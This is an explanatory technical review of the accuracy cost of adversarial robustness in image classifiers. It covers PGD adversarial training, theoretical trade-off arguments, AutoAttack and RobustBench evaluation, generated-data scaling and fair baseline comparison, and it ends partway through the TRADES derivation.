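# Reducing the accuracy cost of adversarial robustness: regularisers, multi-objective training and models gated by uncertainty

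## Why robust classifiers lose accuracy

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Most are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights adjusted during training on labelled pictures. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to see. Researchers have found the same weakness in systems that recognise traffic signs, identify speakers or judge the tone of a text.

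Training can make a network much harder to fool, but the resulting robust model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs than a standard model, which is trained only for accuracy on those inputs. Clean accuracy is the percentage of unattacked test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage it classifies correctly under every change the attacker is allowed to make. Researchers can't test every change, so they estimate robust accuracy with a specific attack, and a stronger attack may lower the estimate.

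The accuracy cost of robustness is how much lower a robust model's clean accuracy is than a standard model's on the same task. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared published robust models with standard models of the same or a related architecture and found mean losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the attack. Researchers disagree about whether the loss comes from the data or the training method, and the cause limits how much accuracy any remedy can recover.

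### Training against an attacker

Any claim of robustness needs a limit on the attacker. Usually, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε, called the attack budget. On CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the common budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training problem as a contest between two optimisations:

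min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over changes δ within ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label and L for the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change to x that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change. Training on inputs altered to raise the model's current loss is called adversarial training.

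The inner problem has no exact solution for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, which shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed small step in the direction that raises the loss.
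4. Pull back to the edge of the budget any pixel that has strayed beyond it. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

Each round computes x′ = Π(x + s · sign(∇ₓL)), where s is the step size and Π is the projection. If a pixel has brightness 100 and the budget is 8, the attacker can set it anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts the pixel at 105 and brightening it raises the loss, steps of 2 move it to 107 and then to 109, which the projection reduces to 108. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps for each training image, then updated the weights on the altered image as if it were an ordinary one.

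Danskin's theorem justifies this last step for smooth functions. Although the worst-case change shifts whenever the weights do, the gradient taken at the worst-case input is still a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only approximate maxima. In the experiments, though, the adversarial loss fell steadily, and 100,000 random restarts on single images ended at very similar loss values, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not find much that PGD missed.

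The wide network in these experiments reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training. Adversarial training at ε = 8/255 lowered its clean accuracy by 7.9 points, to 87.3%, and gave it 45.8% robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack. Small networks did far worse with adversarial training. Some predicted the same class for every image, although standard training of the same networks worked well.

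### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known argument that robust classifiers must lose some accuracy in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They built an artificial task with two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the correct label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. It also has d weak features, each a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η for class +1 or −η for class −1, where η is small.

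Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The sign of each weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean of 0.03 lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. To maximise clean accuracy, a classifier should use this average and ignore the strong feature.

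An attack with ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 away from the label. The average of the weak features, measured in the direction of the label, then moves from +0.03 to −0.03, and the accuracy of a classifier that relies on it drops from 99.9% to about 0.1%. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses it alone scores 95% with or without the attack. The best robust classifier is therefore about five points less accurate on clean data than the best clean classifier, which has almost no robust accuracy.

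No way of combining the features avoids this trade-off. On clean data, the strong feature contradicts the weak ones in 5% of inputs, and the weak ones are right in those cases. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on only 1% of inputs, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of the contradictory cases. Under attack, the features contradict each other in 95% of inputs, and the strong feature is the correct one. The classifier still follows it at most a fifth of the time, which caps robust accuracy at 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. In general, Tsipras and colleagues proved that a clean error of δ permits robust accuracy of at most 19δ. Clean accuracy of 96% therefore allows up to 76% robust accuracy, and 95% allows up to 95%. The bound follows from the data distribution, so it holds for every classifier, even with unlimited training data.

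Real networks show the same trend. On CIFAR-10, their standard model had 92.20% clean accuracy. Adversarial training lowered this to 89.64% at ε = 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. At 8/255, training on half clean and half attacked images instead raised clean accuracy by about five points, to 84.72%, but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%.

The argument holds only if the input has a strong feature that is sometimes wrong, the attack budget is large enough to reverse the weak features, and the input contains no other robust information. Whether photographs or scans meet these conditions is an empirical question. Part of it can be tested directly, by checking whether images contain patterns that predict the class well but reverse under a tiny change.

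Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, ran that test on five medical datasets, borrowing a design from earlier work on natural images. They took training images that a network classified correctly, picked a random wrong class for each, and used PGD at ε = 4/255 to alter the image until the network predicted the wrong class. Then they relabelled the image with that class. To a specialist the new training set would look like ordinary images with random labels. Only the fragile patterns agree with the labels. A fresh network trained on this set, and tested on unaltered images with their true labels, reached 59.24% on tissue slides where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays where guessing would give 50%. (These are balanced accuracies, which weight each class equally.)

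So the fragile patterns are real and useful. When Mouton and colleagues trained robust models on the same data, clean accuracy fell by 2 to 12 points, for example from 88.55% to 76.08% on the tissue slides. The robust models were more accurate on test images degraded by blur, noise or compression, except for the chest X-rays. On these degraded images, the robust model scored 45.78% against the standard model's 24.89% on tissue slides, and 60.90% against 27.72% on retinal scans. Training the standard models to cope with the degradation might have narrowed that gap, but this was not done. The images were also only 32 by 32 pixels, and all the networks shared one design. The study supports the mechanism that Tsipras and colleagues proposed, but it does not show whether a better-trained robust model could have recovered the lost accuracy from robust patterns alone.

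### Whether the classes lie too close together

If no classifier can be both accurate and robust, some inputs of different classes must be so close together that an attacker can make them identical by altering one or both. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from every image in four datasets to the nearest training image of a different class, taking distance as the largest difference at any pixel. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can make the two images identical unless this distance exceeds 2ε.

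| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

All the distances are more than twice the attack budget, apart from those involving a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. The CIFAR-10 distance is nearly seven times the budget. Yang and colleagues then proved that this separation is enough for a classifier to have perfect clean and robust accuracy. Suppose any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, the budget is below r, and the classifier assigns each input to the class with the closest member. An attacker who moves a cat picture by less than r leaves it within r of the cats and more than r from every other class,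 so the prediction stays "cat".

The Tsipras task does not meet the condition, because its weak features follow bell curves whose tails overlap without limit. Yang and colleagues probably went too far in concluding that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. Their theorem concerns all the images that could ever occur in a class, but they measured only the images in a dataset, a difference they acknowledge. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and tens of thousands of samples in a space of that size will tend to lie far apart whatever the underlying classes look like. The classifier in the proof also requires knowledge of every image that could occur in each class. The result does establish that some function classifies these test sets accurately and robustly, but it gives no method for finding that function from the training set.

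Two theoretical papers from late 2026 study the case where classes do touch. Both compare classifiers with the Bayes classifier, which has the highest clean accuracy possible with full knowledge of the data distribution. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) split the excess error of the best possible learning method under attack into a term that shrinks with more training examples and a term that depends on the attack budget. In the worst case, the second term remains even when the distribution is known exactly.

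The second term has a simple geometric source. Suppose the more likely class switches from "cat" to "dog" and back across a narrow strip. A classifier that ignores the strip loses clean accuracy, while one that follows it can be attacked at every input within ε of the strip's edges. When class probabilities change at a steady rate across the boundary, ignoring a strip of width h adds error of order h², and following it adds error of order ε. A robust model should therefore ignore details narrower than roughly √ε, which a standard model keeps. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a related theorem for a simplified kind of transformer network on bell-curve data. Outside one special case, adversarial training in that setting leaves a fixed loss of clean accuracy even with infinite data.

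Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, are more hopeful about the unavoidable part of the accuracy loss for classifiers that can take any shape. They proved that the boundary of the best robust classifier lies within a distance of order ε from the Bayes boundary if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and of order √ε if it has corners. A small perturbation budget ε therefore moves the boundary only a little. Earlier impossibility results often assumed very simple classifiers, such as linear ones, which may be unable to form a boundary that is both accurate and robust.

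The guarantee for finite data, however, requires a number of examples that grows at least as fast as (1/ε) raised to 1.5 times the number of input dimensions. For ε = 8/255 and 3,072 pixel values, this expression gives a number with almost 7,000 digits. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and natural images occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so the figure is not a forecast of how much data is needed. Still, it suggests that data is the limiting resource.

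### What finite data does

Training results support the same conclusion. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.84% of clean training images but only 83.51% of clean test images. Under attack, it classified about 93% of training images correctly, but only 43.51% of test images. The standard model's clean accuracy fell by only 6 points between training and test. The adversarially trained network was therefore big enough to be accurate and robust on the images it had seen, but it did much worse on new ones. Dropout, a common remedy that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised its clean test accuracy to 85.20%, still below the standard model's 93.81%, and left its robust accuracy about level at 43.07%.

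Training on correctly labelled extra examples can make a model worse on ordinary inputs. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains why with an example small enough to work by hand. Suppose the true rule is a noise-free weighted sum of three inputs, with weights (1, 0, θ₃). The training set has one example, which reveals only the third weight. A learner that picks the smallest weights consistent with the data sets the other two to zero, giving (0, 0, θ₃), so only the first weight is wrong, by 1.

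Adding a second example, also correctly labelled, with inputs 1, 1 and 0, shows that the first two weights add up to 1. The smallest weights that satisfy this are ½ and ½. The first weight has improved, but the second, which was exactly right, is now off by ½. If the second input has, say, ten times the variance of the first in ordinary data, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. The correctly labelled example increased the error because the learner picks the smallest weights that fit, regardless of how much each input varies. If the examples had covered all three directions, this harm would have disappeared.

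In adversarial training, the altered images act like the extra example. They force the network to fit local detail around each training image, and when few images constrain the overall shape of the function, the fit can get worse elsewhere. If this is what happens, more data should reduce the loss of accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and standard training did narrow as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion from their own results. With few examples, adversarial training could raise clean accuracy, mainly on handwritten digits, and it lowered accuracy only as data increased. Both patterns may be right, since Raghunathan and colleagues cite concurrent theory by Min and colleagues in which, for weak attackers, the gap first grows with the amount of data and then closes.

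More data need not mean more human labelling. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) makes the point with a curve-fitting problem in which a standard model learns the overall trend from a few labels and can then label further points itself. Robust self-training builds on this idea:

1. Train a standard model on the labelled data.
2. Use it to label a large stock of unlabelled inputs.
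3. Train the robust model on both sets, with a loss that counts clean and attacked versions.

The standard model's labels keep the robust model close to the standard one on typical inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for noise-free linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the robust model has no more clean error than the standard model and attacks do not increase its error. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises disagreement between clean and attacked predictions. The figures that follow are for CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled images, ε = 8/255 and a 20-step PGD attack.

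| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard, with self-training on the unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial training, with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training reduced the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training from 7.9 points to 3.4 and raised robust accuracy by almost 13 points. The loss is 4.6 points when compared with a standard model trained on the same unlabelled images. The labels that a standard model gave these images also mattered. A method that used the images only to make predictions stable, without those labels, reached only 83.2% clean accuracy.

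This explanation assumes that an accurate and robust rule exists. As evidence, Raghunathan and colleagues point to people, who classify the altered pictures without trouble. But Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, the last few points of clean accuracy may depend on those patterns, and no amount of data would make them safe to use. The CIFAR-10 figures are consistent with lack of data causing perhaps half of the accuracy loss, with the source of the rest unsettled. Later work has added synthetic images and used larger networks.

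### Where one can intervene

For a fixed dataset and network, there are four places to act.

The loss is the most obvious place to adjust the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, as Tsipras and colleagues did, shifts the balance. A regulariser, which is a term added to the loss to favour a property such as stable predictions, gives finer control. Such penalties set the trade-off with a single number for the whole training set.

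However, individual examples differ. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simple model in which the useful signal in a hard example is smaller than the attack budget, so an attacker can always cancel it and full robustness on that example is impossible. As the number of hard training examples grows, clean accuracy on hard test examples rises while robust accuracy on them falls. This is a reason to vary the attack strength or the target label between examples.

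One can also change the optimiser, the procedure that turns losses into weight updates. A step that lowers the clean loss sometimes raises the adversarial loss, or the reverse. This is called gradient conflict, and adding the two losses together hides it. Another option is to restrict which weights are updated. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, found that 5% of the weights in a vision transformer accounted for 67.7% of the adversarial gradient during training. Setting those weights to zero cut robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70%, while setting a random 5% to zero cut it only to 39.48%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 85.04% to 29.82%, so these weights also matter for clean accuracy. Updating only weights chosen this way, and keeping the rest at their pretrained values, gave 3 points more clean accuracy and nearly 3 points more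 robust accuracy than LoRA, a common method that trains small add-on matrices.

The fourth place is the system that serves predictions. It can average the outputs of an accurate model and a robust one, or use a gate, a rule that chooses which model to use for each input. The combined system is still a classifier, so any bound that holds for all classifiers applies to it. In the Tsipras task a gate would not help, because an attacked input whose weak features contradict the strong one looks the same as a clean input whose strong feature is wrong. A gate can help only where attacked inputs differ detectably from clean ones, for instance in how confident each model is.

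## Measuring the cost and setting a fair baseline

A new method is worth adopting only if it beats what existing adversarial training achieves with the same data, network and computing budget. A fair test has four steps, which are best taken before choosing a method:

1. Fix the threat model: the changes an attacker may make, their maximum size, and what the attacker knows about the system.
2. Measure clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks. Do this for a standard model, the best existing robust model the budget allows, and the new one.
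3. Repeat the measurements at several operating points. An operating point is one pair of clean and robust accuracy, and most methods have a setting that moves it.
4. Compare all the points of one method with all the points of the other.

A robust accuracy figure applies only to the threat model used to measure it. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255 that has 95.13% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is 72.03% at that budget and 91.74% at 2/255. It is 73.68% against an attacker whose total change to the image is limited to a Euclidean (ℓ2) norm of 0.5, with no separate limit on each pixel.

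Other kinds of image damage need their own tests. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. The standard model scored 74.4%, while the three adversarially trained models scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. However, adversarial training helps on average across many types of image damage.

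### What AutoAttack does

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020):

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It tries to raise the cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss, based on the gap between the scores of the correct class and the best wrong class. It divides this gap by another gap between scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect. Cross-entropy gradients can vanish when a network's scores are extreme.
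- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, judging only by the network's output scores.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Using different attacks matters because some classifiers withstand one or more of them almost completely, and because attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images. Croce and Hein also fixed every setting in advance, so researchers are not tempted to tune an attack badly against their own defence.

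Croce and colleagues compared attacks on a model trained with unlabelled images, using 50 test images. The model classified 46 correctly before any attack, 29 under plain PGD and 27 under APGD-CE. APGD-DLR then caused it to misclassify one of those 27. On the full test set, its accuracy under AutoAttack is 59.53%. TRADES with robust self-training, apparently the same training method, scored 63.1% under a 20-step PGD attack, so the weaker attack overstated robustness by about 3.6 points.

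Researchers often shorten robustness tests to save time. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used 40-step PGD for most of their experiments and note that it tends to give scores about one point higher than AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves FAB out of AutoAttack and uses a quarter of the test images, which gives scores about half a point above the leaderboard's. These shortcuts do little harm if every model in a comparison gets the same test, but they make comparisons with published AutoAttack scores misleading. Even the full AutoAttack can overrate an unusual defence, which then needs to be tested with an adaptive attack designed specifically against it.

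### Comparing fronts

In TRADES, β is the weight of the penalty. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, varied β while holding the rest of a CIFAR-10 recipe constant:

| β | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.46% | 62.32% |
| 3 | 91.83% | 63.03% |
| 4 | 91.30% | 63.11% |
| 5 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 6 | 90.77% | 63.23% |
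| 8 | 90.25% | 63.19% |

Raising β above 5 lowers clean accuracy without improving robustness. The settings from 2 to 5 form a Pareto front, so none of these models improves on another in clean or robust accuracy without being worse on the other measure.

Comparing a new method with TRADES at a single β cannot show whether changing β alone would do as well. Suppose a method scores 92.3% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy. Compared with TRADES at β = 5, it gains 1.2 points of clean accuracy and loses one point of robust accuracy. But TRADES at β = 2 is slightly better than the new method on both measures.

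### What the leaderboard records

RobustBench lists more than 120 models, recording each one's clean accuracy, AutoAttack accuracy, architecture, publication, and whether training used extra data. It also shows the best known robust accuracy, which is lower than the AutoAttack figure if somebody has found a stronger attack. To be listed, a defence must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the input, give the same output every time and run no optimisation while predicting. Croce and colleagues exclude other designs because such designs often make gradient-based attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust.

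The table shows leading entries for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The budget is 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. MeanSparse modifies a trained robust network, MIMIR is a training method for transformers, and MixedNUTS combines a standard network with a robust one.

| Dataset | Entry | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
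|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the top CIFAR-10 model, and Wang and colleagues trained the top CIFAR-100 model. The ranking depends on which measure of robust accuracy one uses. Bunzel reports AutoAttack accuracies for MeanSparse of 75.28% on CIFAR-10, 44.78% on CIFAR-100 and 62.12% on ImageNet, which would put it first on all three. The leaderboard lists it two to three points lower on each, presumably because a stronger attack succeeded.

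The rankings are also getting old. The public repository that holds these tables last changed in March 2025, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, and Bunzel found no model newer than 2024 when he analysed the leaderboard in July 2026. The newer model from Huang and colleagues reaches 95.13% clean and 72.03% robust accuracy. That is 1.5 points above the top CIFAR-10 entry on clean accuracy and 1.7 points below it on robust accuracy, so the model extends the Pareto front. It nearly matches MixedNUTS on clean accuracy, beats it by 2.3 points on robust accuracy, and needs only one network.

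The leaderboard is a poor guide to the accuracy lost by making a model robust. Its standard model for ImageNet is a ResNet-50 with 76.52% clean accuracy. The robust MIMIR model scores two points higher, but only because it is a much larger and more modern network. The measured drop depends heavily on which standard model is used for comparison. On CIFAR-100, Bunzel found a mean drop of 29.5 points against the best published standard model, 17.5 against one with the same or a related architecture, and 14.0 when he included only models with an exact architecture match. He had to use a related architecture in about half of all cases because nobody had published a standard result for the exact one.

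Anyone training a robust model can avoid this problem by also training a standard version of the same network on the same images. The extra compute is modest, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the usual ten-step adversarial training takes about nine times as much compute per step as standard training.

### What data and computing power buy

Wang and colleagues kept the TRADES loss and almost all of an earlier recipe, but changed the source of the extra training images. They generated these images with a newer diffusion model, which starts from a random image and removes noise step by step. The model was trained only on CIFAR-10's training images, so the method used no outside photographs. The model takes the desired class as an input, and that class serves as the image's label.

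| Network and training | Generated images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, 400 epochs | none | 84.55% | 54.37% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 400 epochs | 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 400 epochs | 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 400 epochs | 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 2,400 epochs | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
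| WideResNet-70-16, 2,000 epochs | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |

An epoch here always means 50,000 images, real or generated, so the first four rows used the same amount of training. Adding a million generated images raised clean accuracy by 6.6 points and robust accuracy by 9.0 points. More images helped little unless the network was larger or trained for longer. Image quality also affected robust accuracy, which with a million generated images was 63.35% when the generator took 20 denoising steps but 57.78% when it took only five, which left visibly worse statistics.

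Bartoldson and colleagues then worked out how to divide a computing budget between a larger network and more images. They trained eight sizes of network on up to 100 million generated images and fitted the formula

L = A/Nᵖ + B/D^q + E

where L is the loss under attack, N the number of weights in the network, D the number of training images, and A, B, p and q fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited N and D. Both B and E depend on the quality of the images. The computing cost of training is proportional to N × D, so for a fixed budget a larger network means fewer images. The fit recommends increasing both at about the same rate when the images are good.

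By this standard, the earlier WideResNet-70-16, with 267 million weights, was too large for its data. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same compute, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 93.11% compared with 93.25%. A larger compute budget then produced the model at the top of the leaderboard, which has 73.71% robust accuracy.

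The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, regardless of computing power. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong. Assuming they would have recognised every image the model got right, their average accuracy was 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original class unrecognisable or produced a plausible picture of something else. Excluding these images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

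The study is very small, with only three raters, all from the research team, but its finding weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that the classes are well separated. Even if photographs of different classes lie far apart, a change within a single budget can sometimes produce an image that people put in another class.

Changing the architecture has since moved the baseline again. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, a vision transformer trained with the TRADES loss and 50 million generated images had 94.35% clean and 71.31% robust accuracy without any of their own additions.

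### Why gains shrink on a stronger recipe

What Huang and colleagues added was a term in the loss that makes the classifier's internal features resemble those of a diffusion model. They tested it on several recipes, which shows how much its benefit depends on the starting point:

| Starting recipe | Clean / robust before | Clean / robust after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, no generated images | 84.62% / 55.27% | 89.18% / 57.71% | 4.56 / 2.44 |
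| WideResNet-28-10, 1 million | 91.12% / 63.35% | 92.32% / 64.09% | 1.20 / 0.74 |
| WideResNet-28-10, 20 million | 92.44% / 67.31% | 93.17% / 67.86% | 0.73 / 0.55 |
| Vision transformer, 50 million | 94.35% / 71.31% | 95.13% / 72.03% | 0.78 / 0.72 |

This method keeps some of its advantage when generated images are added, but others do not. In the same comparison, a modified version of the TRADES penalty raised robust accuracy by 1.88 points without generated images. With 20 million generated images, it raised robust accuracy by 0.44 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.28 points. Wang and colleagues tested five ways of distorting training images to add variety, including one designed for adversarial training that had done best when no extra data was available. With a million generated images, none improved robust accuracy over simple cropping and flipping.

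This is probably because many of these techniques address the same problem. Without extra data, adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images peaks early and then falls while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. A regulariser or a distortion can slow that decline, but the regulariser adds little once generated images have removed it. A gain measured on a small ResNet with only the original 50,000 images is therefore weak evidence of a gain with any stronger training recipe. If a full-scale run takes too much compute, adding a million generated images to the small experiment is a reasonable substitute.

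### Chance, checkpoints and unequal resources

Training the same network twice gives slightly different results because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. Over five runs, Wang and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 91.12% ± 0.15 and a robust accuracy of 63.35% ± 0.12. For robust accuracy, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.17 points, so a gap of less than roughly 0.35 points could easily be chance. By that test, the β settings from 4 to 8 cannot be distinguished by robust accuracy.

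The test set is also a sample, and repeating the training does not remove its sampling error. First and second place on ImageNet are 0.12 percentage points apart, or six of the 5,000 test images.

The choice of which checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) to report can matter far more than the seed. In a 400-epoch run without generated images, Wang and colleagues found an AutoAttack accuracy of 54.57% at the best checkpoint, after 86 epochs, and 44.89% at the end. Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last could therefore show a gain of almost ten points even if the methods were equally good. With 20 million generated images, the best and last checkpoints never differed by more than 0.3 points.

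Reporting the best checkpoint is legitimate if it is chosen on a separate validation set, but choosing it by test accuracy favours checkpoints that scored well partly by chance. The same applies to choosing β, the mixing weight of a combined model and the threshold of a gate.

Model size and compute need the same care. MixedNUTS runs two large networks on every image, so a fair baseline is a single network, or a plain average of robust networks, that uses the same total compute per prediction. Differences in training time can also skew a comparison. At one million generated images, the feature-matching term of Huang and colleagues raised robust accuracy by 0.74 points for the same number of epochs. Doubling the epochs without the term raised it by 0.61 points, but improved clean accuracy much less than the term did. On ImageNet, their models start from weights pretrained on other images,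 so their baseline should too.

### When more clean accuracy is worth less robustness

Two models on the same front differ only in what they give up, so choosing between them requires some idea of how often attacks happen. Let p be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. Average accuracy is then

(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy.

If a change gains G points of clean accuracy and loses L points of robust accuracy, the average changes by (1 − p)G − pL. This is positive as long as

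p < G / (G + L).

In an invented example, model A has 85% clean and 55% robust accuracy, and model B has 89% and 49%. Going from A to B gains 4 points of clean accuracy (G = 4) and loses 6 points of robust accuracy (L = 6), so the break-even share of attacked inputs is 4/(4 + 6), or 40%. If attackers alter 10% of inputs, A averages 82% and B 85%. At 40% both average 73%, and above that A is better.

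The comparison between standard and robust models depends heavily on the baseline. The leaderboard's standard CIFAR-10 model has 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, while the top robust model has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The standard model has the higher average accuracy only if fewer than 1.5% of inputs are under attack. If the baseline is instead the best published standard model, with 99.5% clean accuracy and an assumed robust accuracy of zero, that threshold rises to 7.3%.

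The formula assumes that attackers pick inputs at random, as if sampling from a test set, but real attackers have no reason to do this. Suppose a change gains 4 points of clean accuracy and loses 1 point of robust accuracy, so the break-even share is 80%. If all of that loss falls in one of ten equally common classes, robust accuracy in that class drops by 10 points. If attackers care only about that class, perhaps because it is the one a content filter blocks, L is effectively 10 and the break-even share falls to 29%.

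An attacker who can keep trying changes the calculation in the other direction. Suppose any of ten different pictures would serve the attacker's purpose, and each attempt fails independently with a probability equal to the robust accuracy. All ten attempts then fail 2.8% of the time at 70% robust accuracy and 1.2% of the time at 64%. The six-point difference hardly matters to this attacker, who almost always succeeds against either model. The share p is not fixed either, since successful attacks tend to attract more attacks.

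Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally. If an ordinary error does harm c and a successful attack does harm a, the condition becomes p < cG / (cG + aL). With G = 4 and L = 6 as before, and a successful attack 100 times as harmful as an ordinary error, the break-even share of hostile inputs falls from 40% to about 0.7%. An operator would then need to be confident that fewer than one input in 150 is hostile before giving up robustness for those four points. The calculation also assumes that every attacker uses the full budget. Averaging over many budgets would account for weaker attacks.

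## Penalising disagreement between clean and attacked predictions

Most newer penalties modify a baseline called TRADES, which penalises disagreement between clean and attacked predictions. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) derived TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* by splitting a model's errors under attack into two kinds.

### Two kinds of robust error

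An attacker who may change an input by up to ε succeeds in two cases. Either the model already misclassifies the input, or it classifies the input correctly but a different prediction lies within ε. No input falls into both cases, so

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. One of the original TRADES models had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Its robust error of 43.39% consists of 15.08 points of clean error and 28.31 points of boundary error. Ordinary adversarial training combines both kinds of error in a single loss, so it can't weight them separately.

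Training cannot minimise these error rates directly. A tiny change to the weights usually leaves every prediction in the same class, so the gradient of an error count is zero almost everywhere. Zhang and colleagues needed a smooth substitute, which they first worked out for two classes. Suppose the network outputs one score f(x), whose sign gives the predicted class, and the label y is +1 or −1. A clean error means that f(x)·y is negative. A successful attack on a correctly classified input means that f(x)·f(x′) is zero or negative for some permitted x′. Both conditions depend on the sign of a product, so the same function φ, which is large for negative products and small for large positive ones, can replace both error counts:

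average of [ φ(f(x)·y) + max over x′ within ε of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) ]

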